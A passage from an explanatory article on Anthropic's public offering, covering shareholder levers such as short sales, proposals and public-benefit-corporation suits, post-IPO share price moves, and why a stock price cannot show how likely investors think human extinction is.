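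An investor can also sell borrowed shares to bet that the price will fall. The bet would pay off after a scandal or a cyberattack, but no one would be alive to collect after human extinction.

Shareholders can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, for example to ask for a report on safety spending. Under the SEC's rule as of 2025, an investor needed to have held $25,000 of shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer, to submit a proposal, so someone who bought in the offering would have to wait until November 2027. Such proposals are usually advice to the board, and the founders can vote them down. But Anthropic would have to publish the result, and a large vote against management by other shareholders would embarrass management.

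Delaware law gives shareholders a more unusual right, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Shareholders who together own at least 2% of a listed company of this kind, or shares worth at least $2 million if that is less, can sue to enforce its duty to weigh other interests alongside profit. At the closing price on 3 December, about 16,500 shares were worth $2 million. The people whom the company's conduct affects cannot bring this lawsuit themselves, so they depend on investors to do it.

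Shareholders who sued the directors would have a hard case to win. Directors meet their duty if they make an informed decision, have no personal conflict of interest, and don't choose something that no sensible person would approve. Anthropic's directors could say that they weighed the danger and decided that a careful company should stay among the leaders. A judge would probably accept that as a reasonable balance, even if many experts disagreed.

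### What the share price shows

Investors were keen to buy the shares at first, then less sure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that the stock rose 17% on its first day, even though the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of the exchange's shares, fell 2.3%. The stock closed at $88.91 the next day and was below its $83 offer price as late as 25 November. By 3 December it had risen for six sessions in a row to $121.04, nearly 50% above its lowest close, according to MarketWatch.

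These prices don't show how likely investors think extinction is. The prospectus did not change between 25 November and 3 December, and people's beliefs about humanity's survival are unlikely to have changed enough in a week to move the price by half. Changing hopes for profit, demand from index funds and ordinary speculation are more plausible explanations. The shares also weren't trading when the warning leaked in September or when Anthropic published it in October, so no one can compare the price just before investors learned of it with the price just after.

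Nobody can tell from a share's price whether its buyer sees a risk of extinction, because higher expected growth can offset that risk in the valuation formula. If the required return is 8%, an investor who sees no danger of extinction and expects 4% growth values a cash flow of 10 at 250. Another who sees a 1% chance of extinction every year but expects 5% growth also values it at 250, so both would pay the same price for the share.
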